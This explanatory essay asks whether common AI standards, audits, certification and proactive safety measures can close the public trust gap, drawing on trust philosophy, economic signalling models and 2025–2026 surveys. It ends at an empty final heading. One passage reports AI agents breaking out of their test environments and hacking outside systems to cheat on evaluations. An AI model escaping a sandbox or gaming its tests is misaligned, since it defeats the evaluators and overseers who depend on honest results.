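# Can Common Standards and Proactive Safety Measures Build Trust in AI?

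## What trust in AI and common standards mean

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to rely on an AI system, or on the company that makes it, without being able to check it fully. A common standard is a written requirement or method that many companies agree or are required to follow. Governments and AI companies have proposed common standards, along with safety work done before any harm occurs, to close the trust gap, in which many people use AI but few trust its makers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, while about six in ten adults lack confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly.

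### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that people need to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. She therefore rejects the aim of simply increasing trust, which a gap of this kind might seem to call for in the case of AI. The investors who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust. To place trust well, O'Neill argues, people have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She might trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

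Trustworthiness is how far a system or its maker deserves to be trusted, and people may trust either one more or less than it deserves. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives the examples of Madoff's clients, who trusted someone untrustworthy, and parents who exposed children to measles by refusing the MMR vaccine, which deserved their trust.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines when trust matches trustworthiness. It argues that trust always concerns a "contract", a specific behaviour the user expects, such as accurate answers or equal treatment of different groups. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of behaving as the contract specifies. A user trusts the model if the user believes it has this capability and accepts the risk of being wrong. The trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes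 it. Researchers can test this by measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If trust does not change, it was unwarranted.

Their example is a program with a polished interface. Polished interfaces often come with good models, because a large budget tends to pay for both. But a user who trusts the program because of its interface will keep trusting it after its predictions go bad, so that trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. A safety certificate could create unwarranted trust in the same way. It supports warranted trust only if a bad product would fail to get one or would lose it.

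Measuring trust is harder than defining it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour, and report that the two often diverge. Some people say they trust a system but never use it. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. The spread of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people trust them. *Trust or Check?* (2026) favours a behavioural measure, treating trust as a reduction in how much a user checks a system. The user might check the chatbot's answer, or might look up how regulators had audited the system. Standards matter mainly to users who look up audits or would like to.

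Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, and cannot trust it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A person may come to rely on leftovers from a colleague who happens to bring too much lunch every day, but trusting the colleague to share, or feeling betrayed when the leftovers stop, makes sense only if the colleague has in some way committed to sharing. Everett and colleagues reply that people nonetheless treat AI as something they can trust. The distinction is still useful for thinking about standards, because companies can make commitments even if software cannot, and a standard puts a commitment into words that outsiders can hold a company to.

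### Trust in the system, its maker and its overseers

Flanders and Nungsari (2026) warn in *Conditional Values* against treating trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators as interchangeable. A person can rely on a chatbot to shorten a letter, yet doubt that the company will keep the letter private and expect little of the regulator responsible for ensuring that it does. In their account, people may view AI favourably because they expect sound institutions to govern it, or because they distrust the human intermediaries it might replace. Better oversight would presumably appeal to people with the first reason and do little for those with the second, but the survey they analysed cannot show how many people have each.

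In practice, the objects of trust are hard to separate. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes accounts on which trust in an AI system always includes trust in the institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms around it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites cross-national data in which confidence in AI's developers and regulation was the strongest driver of trust in AI. However, that confidence is specific to AI. Danes have high trust in their public institutions but only moderate trust in AI, so a respected public body cannot count on its endorsement to make people trust an AI product.

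### Four kinds of standard

An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. For example, the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, gives AI applications a common format for connecting to outside tools and data. A product that follows the protocol perfectly can still be unsafe.

Test standards specify how to measure something, and performance standards add a minimum score. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, sets out methods for measuring how well machine-learning classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) perform, but it sets no minimum score. A buyer can compare results from two companies that follow it, but still has to decide what is good enough.

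A management standard concerns the organisation. The best-known example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). ISO describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. According to *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a guide by the certifier NSF, the main clauses cover leadership, planning (including risk and impact assessments), operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and an annex lists controls for matters such as bias, transparency and data governance.

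Disclosure standards specify what a company must publish. Jacovi and Miller list several formats, including datasheets, which document the data behind a model, and model cards, which report how a trained model performs. AI developers now also publish system cards with major models, covering capabilities, tests and risks. A developer can meet a disclosure standard by filling in every field, even if the results it reports are alarming.

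### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, jointly write AI standards. Companies follow these standards by choice unless a law or contract requires them to.

The European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee is drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act, though the drafting has run late. Once the EU cites one of these standards, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Adoption in Europe without citation does not give this presumption. For example, iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists a 2026 European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 from the Slovenian standards institute, but the EU would have to cite that edition before following it gave a company the presumption.

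The main US government institute for AI standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It writes voluntary guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and works on ways to measure them.

Industry also writes its own standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop and share safety practices. Such a group knows the technology best, but it also has the strongest interest in requirements that its members can easily meet, and it lacks a regulator's power to punish. In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security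 Agency. The article asks Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that could both set rules and enforce them.

### From a written standard to a certificate

Suppose a company wants to convince hospitals that its diagnostic assistant is safe. It picks a standard, tests the assistant, opens its records to an auditor and receives a certificate from a body that an accreditor has approved. The hospitals cannot examine the assistant themselves, so they rely on the company, the auditor, the certification body and the accreditor. Jacovi and Miller call this trust by proxy, and note that whether these experts deserve trust is a question about people rather than AI.

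The standard itself may miss what patients care about. Patients want a fair assistant, but fairness has several formal measures, each capturing a different aspect, and according to Jacovi and Miller no solution satisfies them all. Whoever drafts the standard has to choose among them, so a company can comply fully while patients still think the assistant is unfair.

Testing depends on assumptions that can easily fail. Jacovi and Miller require that the test data represent the cases the system will handle, that those cases change little over time, and that the score measure the behaviour people want. An assistant that did well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's, or on the same hospital's a few years later. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, may also cheat on their tests. Nguyen's article recounts reports from the summer of 2026 of agents that broke out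 of their test environments and hacked outside systems to do so. A high score obtained this way is not evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure.

An auditor then examines the evidence, but the auditor's independence is a weak point. Nguyen writes that AI companies have in many cases paid the same reviewers for testing and evaluation services, and have hired away their staff with better pay. A reviewer who hopes for another contract or a job has a reason to be lenient. Nguyen proposes that companies fund evaluators through a separate non-profit grantmaker. Auditors can also judge only what the company lets them see, and even a careful audit can look at the wrong thing. O'Neill recalls a midwife who told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

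Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 have their own rules. The subjects listed in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* include how long an audit should take, surveillance after the first certificate, and procedures for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. If certifiers never suspend or withdraw certificates, a certificate soon shows only that a company once met the standard. Certifiers also have commercial interests. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, the British certifier BSI offers customers the standard, training, an assessment before certification and the certification itself.

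The most likely failure at this stage is that the customer misreads the certificate. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that management standards of this sort cover an organisation's practices and processes, whereas the EU's AI Act covers individual systems and their safety as products. A hospital would be wrong to take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that the assistant diagnoses correctly, because the company may have an excellent routine for assessing risks and still make a mediocre product.

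Accreditation is approval to act as a certifier. BSI reports that it was the first body that UKAS, the British accreditor, approved to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditors examine how certifiers work and do not normally retest the AI, so a fault in the original test can go undetected at every later stage. Adding another layer of checkers would not solve this, because somebody would have to check them too. A lecture on the University of Cambridge's trust and technology site finds no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians: "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete".

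### Safety measures before harm

A proactive safety measure is a step a company takes before harm occurs, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, letting outsiders examine it during development, or pausing a training run until better safeguards are ready. Recalls, fines and compensation come afterwards. Incident reports, in which companies tell an authority, one another or the public about harmful or unintended events, also come afterwards, but one company's report may let another prevent the same accident.

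Proactive measures and common standards only partly overlap, since a company can pause on its own initiative without a standard, and a standard can deal entirely with what to do after an accident. The case for combining them is strongest where caution is expensive, because a company that delays a product alone may lose customers to one that does not. Nguyen recounts that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

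It is hard to earn trust through prevention because when it works, no harm occurs, and outsiders can seldom tell a careful company from a lucky one. O'Neill remarks in her lecture that scandals get the attention, while trustworthy performance is seen as normal and goes unrecorded. A company that publishes the faults it caught before release may even look worse than a rival that never searched for any.

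### Conduct and opinion

O'Neill argues in the same lecture that audit and other systems of accountability give people and institutions a reason to behave well and give everyone else evidence for deciding whom to trust. She therefore asks whether any such system actually improves performance and whether it helps people place and refuse trust intelligently. In her view, some systems fail on both counts and others on one. Medical consent forms are her example of a failure to inform. The doctors are very likely trustworthy, but patients cannot understand the paperwork and may trust their doctors less because of it.

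O'Neill's evidence on whether trust has declined is less firm. Her 2009 lecture describes two or three decades in which institutions faced ever stricter accountability while polls generally reported declining trust, and she wonders whether accountability was the wrong remedy. In her talk on rebuilding trust, however, she finds that polls show little decline in trust, because the public already distrusted journalists and politicians twenty years earlier. On either reading, stricter accountability did not visibly raise trust, though whether it improved conduct remains open.

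For AI, there are likewise two questions: whether common standards and proactive measures change what companies do, and whether any such change affects public opinion. The first requires evidence about conduct, ideally from comparing companies that follow a standard with similar ones that do not, or the same companies before and after they adopt it. For the second, the test that Jacovi and Miller devised for a single model can be applied to a whole industry, so that trust should rise when companies become safer and fall when they become less safe. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti complain that debates about AI offer many ways to raise trust without considering whether the technology deserves it. A labelling scheme that raised trust without changing conduct would narrow the trust gap but leave the people it persuaded no safer.

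## How a shared standard could create trust in theory

The case for common standards starts from the fact that an AI company knows more about the safety of its product than its customers do. Economists worked out the consequences of such gaps in knowledge in the 1970s, with used cars and job applicants as examples.

### Hidden quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explains why a nearly new car sells for so much less than a new one. An owner soon learns whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. Because that price reflects average quality, it is too low for the owners of good cars, and many of them keep their cars. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

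In Akerlof's numerical example, the market disappears. Car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale would benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, owners offer only the cars worth 1 or less to them. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for one. Lowering the price does not help, because average quality falls with it. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three quarters of that price to a buyer.

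The market for AI has not disappeared. Customers can try a chatbot and see whether it is useful, but they cannot see whether its developer tested it for dangerous flaws. Applied to AI, Akerlof's argument therefore mainly predicts too little safety work, rather than too few sales. A developer that tests thoroughly cannot charge extra for it, because customers cannot tell that developer from a careless one. Akerlof observes that in such markets, a seller who offers good quality raises the average for all sellers, so the reward goes mainly to the whole group.

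Akerlof also describes remedies, including guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less, and licences, such as a doctor's, which certify a level of skill. Guarantees and brands work best when customers notice that something has gone wrong. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) explains why AI customers often won't notice. Some attributes, such as whether a system treats groups fairly, become visible only over many cases. Others, such as how rigorously a company tested a system before release, are invisible without inside information. Certification looks promising for AI because a certifier can collect the cases and inspect the company's records.

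### When a certificate is informative

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) uses education to show why a credential must be harder for weak candidates to earn than for strong ones. Suppose half of all workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, in money and effort, and makes neither group better at the job. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement would cost the less productive workers 1.5 and raise their pay by only 1, so they get no education. The more productive workers get the same raise at a cost of 0.75, so they complete the 1.5 units. The employer then finds that the educated workers really are more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units gives this result.

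If education cost both groups the same, it could not separate them. Spence shows that a useless credential can still persist. Suppose the credential requires only 0.4 units of education and the employer assumes that anyone without it is unproductive. Everyone then gets the credential, because they would lose more in wages without it than the education costs, and the employer learns nothing from it.

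Passing an audit serves the same purpose for an AI developer as education does for a worker in Spence's example. A certification fee doesn't distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, because both can pay it. A demanding test distinguishes them better, because an unsafe developer has to repair its system or fool the auditor to pass. Repairing the system would also make it safer, whereas education in Spence's example doesn't improve anyone's work.

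Cihon and colleagues draw on research into certification to suggest how to keep a certificate accurate. Assessors should be independent, gather their own evidence and return regularly, and companies that fail should lose customers or reputation. The assessment should not be so demanding that good companies stay away. Spence's model supports this: raising the requirement from 1.1 units to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and wastes more of their effort. Even an accurate certificate can be based on the wrong criteria. Cihon and colleagues imagine a rule that requires developers to use a certain dataset because it represents different groups well. The rule would hold systems back once better datasets appeared.

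### How much a certificate should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much confidence a certificate justifies:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

Suppose customers know that 30 of every 100 developers are safe, but don't know which ones. A strict audit passes 90% of safe developers and 10% of unsafe ones. A lenient audit also passes 90% of safe developers, but it passes 70% of unsafe ones.

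| | Strict audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developers that pass | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Unsafe developers that pass | 7 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| Chance that a developer that passed is safe | 27 ÷ 34, about 79% | 27 ÷ 76, about 36% |
| Chance that a developer that failed is safe | 3 ÷ 66, about 5% | 3 ÷ 24, about 13% |

The strict certificate raises the probability from 30% to about 79%, and the lenient one barely changes it. In this example, catching more unsafe developers would also raise the probability further than failing fewer safe ones. It would rise to only 81% if the strict audit passed every safe developer, but to about 89% if the audit passed 5% of unsafe developers instead of 10%.

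Customers who do not know the pass rates can badly misjudge a certificate. Someone who mistakes the lenient certificate for the strict one will be 79% confident when only 36% is justified, and the lenient auditor's clients would profit from this unwarranted trust.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels to show outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by it at the highest. They place the best current practice in AI at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

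### The reputation commons

Companies may also need a standard to protect themselves from their rivals' mistakes. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) used the term "reputation commons" for a reputation that a whole industry shares and any single firm can damage. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, explain that this happens when outsiders cannot judge one firm independently of the others. News of contaminated spinach, for example, hurt sales of all salad products. They also cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did.

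In a simple example with five AI companies, safety work costs a company 3 and improves the industry's reputation, which brings a benefit of 2 to each of the five, including the company that did the work. The table shows one company's net gain.

| Other companies doing safety work | Gain if it does the work | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
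| 4 | 7 | 8 |

If all five do the work, each receives 10, pays 3 and gains 7. If none does, each gains nothing. Yet in every row, a company gains 1 more by leaving the work to the others. A company that does so for this reason is a free rider, and if all five do, the industry ends up with no safety work. Even if the companies promise to cooperate, each would still gain 1 more by breaking its promise.

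A penalty of more than 1 would deter companies from skipping the work. If inspectors caught only one offender in four, the penalty would have to exceed 4. But an industry body may struggle to impose it. Barnett and King note that antitrust law often prevents such bodies from controlling and punishing their members, and Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that a firm can escape punishment by leaving a voluntary programme. The penalty therefore needs the force of law, or membership has to offer something a company would not want to lose.

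Some cooperation may survive without either. If two companies did the work and three did nothing, the two would still gain 1 each, so each might continue because it expected the arrangement to collapse if it quit. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* reports evidence from the chemical industry that fits this motive better than a desire for members-only benefits.

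Adding up the companies' contributions may be too optimistic. Fauchart and Cowan argue in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, one whose level depends on the worst contributor. Suppose that each company receives 10 only if all five do the work, and nothing otherwise. A company that trusts the other four now has good reason to join in, since it gains 7 by doing so and nothing by shirking. But if a single company holds out, the other four each lose 3. If the AI industry's reputation works this way, a standard that covered most but not all developers would do little to protect it, although the standard could still prevent accidents at the companies it covered.

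The theory is also about reputation, which companies can improve without improving safety. In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram acknowledge the criticism that self-regulation can therefore serve as a smokescreen. In the five-company example, suppose an advertising campaign costs the company that runs it 1 and brings each of the five companies 2. Each company would gain by running a campaign even if no other company did, so no enforcement would be needed.

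### Voluntary programmes as clubs

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) explains how a voluntary programme can reward members enough to keep them. It studies environmental programmes and compares them to clubs. Members do costly work that benefits the public, and in return they may use the programme's name. The name is valuable because the programme can deny it to outsiders and one member's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others. In the five-company example, a badge worth more than 1 to each member would make joining and doing the work worthwhile.

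A company would gain even more if it could take the badge without doing the work. Potoski and Prakash identify three "swords" against this: outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions. All three cost money, and the programme has to adapt them to its members. For instance, some small firms shirk because they lack the staff or knowledge to comply, so training them may achieve more than threatening them.

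Strict requirements make the badge more valuable but attract fewer members. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash consider this tension inherent in all clubs. More members make a badge better known, but a badge that every company holds does not identify the leaders. A club can compromise by offering tiers, like the four levels of the LEED scheme for buildings. Customers must also be willing to reward members, which Potoski and Prakash treat as a separate problem. If hospitals buy the cheapest diagnostic assistant regardless of its certificate, developers gain little from joining even a rigorous club.

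A club may also attract the wrong members. Akerlof describes this as adverse selection in health insurance, where a higher premium drives away healthy people and leaves the insurer with those who expect to need treatment. Lenox applies the idea to industry codes. Membership can help a firm show in court that it took due care, which is worth most to the firms most likely to cause harm. Dirtier firms did tend to join the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Firms with this legal protection may then take less care, a problem known as moral hazard.

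Adverse selection weakens even a good audit. If only 10 of every 100 applicants are safe, the strict audit passes 9 safe developers and 9 unsafe ones, so a certified developer has a 50% chance of being safe instead of 79%. Customers therefore need to know who applies for a voluntary certificate, as well as how strict the audit is, to interpret it.

### When the audited company pays

In many industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, and competition adds to it, because lenient auditors win business if clients move to whoever passes them. Audits can then become more lenient even if the written standard stays the same.

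Letting developers choose their auditors can make certification less reliable, even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each developer can approach three strict auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only a favourable result. An unsafe developer's chance of at least one pass rises from 10% to 27%. Nearly every safe developer now passes as well, but the chance that a certified developer is safe still falls from 79% to about 61%.

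Auditors have a reputation to protect, since nobody would trust a certificate from a firm known to be lenient. But this restrains them only if customers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. This is the problem Akerlof described, with auditors in place of cars. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before staff move between companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They suggest that a non-profit "auditor of auditors" supervise the firms, with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

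*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, developers and regulators with evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread. Safe development and user trust emerge in the model only if regulators, too, have an incentive to do their job well. Governments can provide that incentive by rewarding good regulators, which produces some trust if the AI is not too risky for users. Users can also provide it by trusting AI only when its regulator is effective, which works if regulation is not too expensive. Ordinary users would then need reliable news about how regulators perform, which is a lot to expect. The model also leaves out learning through use. *Trust or Check?* notes that earlier models of this kind had users and developers interact only once.

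### Standards as barriers to entry

Any body strong enough to enforce a standard could also abuse it. Akerlof warned that institutions created to solve the problem of hidden quality can lead to harmful concentrations of power. Yue and Ingram cite research finding that large firms steer industry bodies towards their own interests, and note that established members can shut rivals out of a programme. Fear of such abuse can prevent a standard from forming. After a sweatshop scandal in 1995, some Californian clothing companies tried to organise an alliance against sweatshops, but their competitors suspected the alliance was a move against them, and the efforts failed.

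The largest AI developers could write requirements that they already meet and that smaller rivals cannot afford. A $2 million audit would cost 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for a company with revenue of $10 million. Open-weight developers publish the numerical parameters of their models for anyone to download, so copies run on other people's computers. These developers could not meet a requirement to monitor every user or to withdraw a faulty model.

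Defenders of standards reply that a threshold can exempt developers below a certain revenue, computing budget or level of capability. Brundage and colleagues, for example, direct their proposal at frontier developers and recommend a higher level of assurance for those closest to the state of the art. Certification might even help newcomers, since a credible certificate could reassure customers who don't recognize their brand.

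Thresholds address the objection better for small developers than for open-weight ones. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, which would include a strong open-weight model. Exempting such a model because its weights are public would make little sense if it is as dangerous as a closed one. It would be fairer for the standard to specify a result, such as resistance to misuse under realistic attack, and let each developer choose how to achieve it. Some open-weight models might still fail, but the standard would then exclude them because of a risk rather than a business model. Under the reputation commons, an accident at an exempt company could also damage the reputation of all the others.

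### Predictions

If these theories are right, companies that join a code with audits and penalties should improve more than similar companies outside it. Companies that join a code without audits and penalties should improve no more than outsiders, and may do worse if the code attracts the least careful companies. Auditors should report more faults when someone other than the company they audit chooses and pays them.

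People who understand how an audit works should trust a strict certificate more than a lenient one, and should lose trust in a company that fails the audit. If any official-looking label raises trust equally, certificates are working as advertising. An accident at one company should also reduce trust in its competitors, but by less when outsiders have good information about each individual company.

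If the entry-barrier objection is right, smaller developers will leave the market or stop releasing models after a standard takes effect, with the greatest losses just above the threshold. If they leave at the same rate as comparable developers that the standard does not cover, the objection is much weaker.

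## What surveys say about trust and standards

Pollsters have often asked people whether they trust AI and whether they want rules for it, but much less often whether a rule would change their trust, which is what matters for closing the trust gap.

### Trust in AI and its makers

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a survey series with Bentley University, found that 27% of US adults have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 31% a year earlier. The drop ended two years of gradual improvement, though trust remains higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell much more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

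The people who run AI companies are no more trusted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults published on 30 September, found that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some and 45% had none. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC poll that asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine executives by name. In that poll, 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at only 35%. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

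AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports interviews with 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace.

Trust varies far more between countries than it has from year to year. Between November 2024 and January 2025, a team at Melbourne Business School worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

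People also differ in how much they trust their governments to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on AI, includes a 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling firm Ipsos. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. But when the Pew Research Center asked Americans that spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", 44% did. The 13-point gap between the two American results is more than three times the drop Gallup measured in trust in business, so trends are credible only when one pollster repeats the same question.

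### Support for standards

Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Because the question included the possibility of slower development, this result is stronger evidence of support than agreement with safety standards alone would be. Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of AI development in the US. 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

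For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight polled 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. Of these, 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review of such systems before deployment. Fewer, 80%, would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

These near-unanimous figures overstate how settled opinion is. The disclosure question mentioned no drawbacks, and the four published answers, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, leaving nobody undecided. Verasight reported many undecided answers on other questions. When asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute between the government and an AI company, 35% were not sure. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they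 didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. In the survey, 54% of Americans favoured having the government write the rules for AI, 53% favoured having companies work together on a shared set, and 16% favoured letting each company set its own. For testing AI systems before release, 72% favoured independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The shares overlap because people could favour several arrangements. A common standard written by the industry is thus about as popular as government rules, but most people want independent experts to do the testing.

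British opinion is similar. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a late 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society and argues for stronger regulation. Of those polled, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 89% agreed that AI products should not be released until proved safe, even if that slowed things down.

Support for regulation depends partly on the alternative respondents are given, and it is lower when the alternative is something they want. In a survey that Ipsos conducted with Google, which Stanford HAI also reports, 58% of respondents across 21 countries thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% gave priority to protecting affected industries through regulation. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's result, since shielding an industry from competition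 is different from testing a product for danger.

### Who should oversee AI

Americans agree much more on the need for AI oversight than on who should do it. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. They asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered six or higher, including 48% who answered ten.

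They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but some of those people may have distrusted every option. The question is also an imperfect measure of views on standards, because someone might want a company to operate an AI system and a public agency to inspect it.

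*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which Navigator Research, a US polling project, asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first with 48%, and a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration came second with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%. Another 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

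The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports on a survey of 3,513 UK residents, which the institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute. More than 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. But in the later poll that Parker describes, 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

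Many Americans doubt both AI companies and political parties on AI. In a Verasight poll, 43% thought the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. When AP-NORC asked which political party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither. These doubts may help explain the appeal of independent experts. But the polls describe these experts only in general terms, and a named auditor with a track record and a paying client might be less popular.

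### Would a standard raise trust?

Few pollsters have asked people directly whether a measure would raise their trust. One that has is Just Capital, a non-profit that rates companies' conduct. Its *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an online survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026. In the survey, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that companies could evaluate each model more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. So at least 17% supported a slowdown without expecting it to raise their trust. Some of them may have thought it would make AI safer.

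*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covers standards specifically. It reports the share of people who agreed that they "would be more willing to trust an AI system" under each of eight conditions.

| Condition | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors the system's accuracy and reliability | 84% |
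| Organisations train employees in safe and responsible use | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system adheres to international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party provides assurance | 74% |

Five in six respondents said an international standard would make them more trusting, but most probably approved of safeguards in general and did not weigh them one by one. Seven of the eight conditions in the table lie within four points of one another, even though they include safeguards as different as staff training and a binding law. The eighth, third-party assurance, came last, which is odd given how many Americans want independent experts to test AI. Some respondents may not have known what "assurance", an auditing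 term, meant.

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about comfort with AI, which is a looser idea than trust. In its survey, 72% of the British public said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022/23. Smaller shares said the same about procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and more information about how AI had contributed to a decision (61%).

### How far to believe the answers

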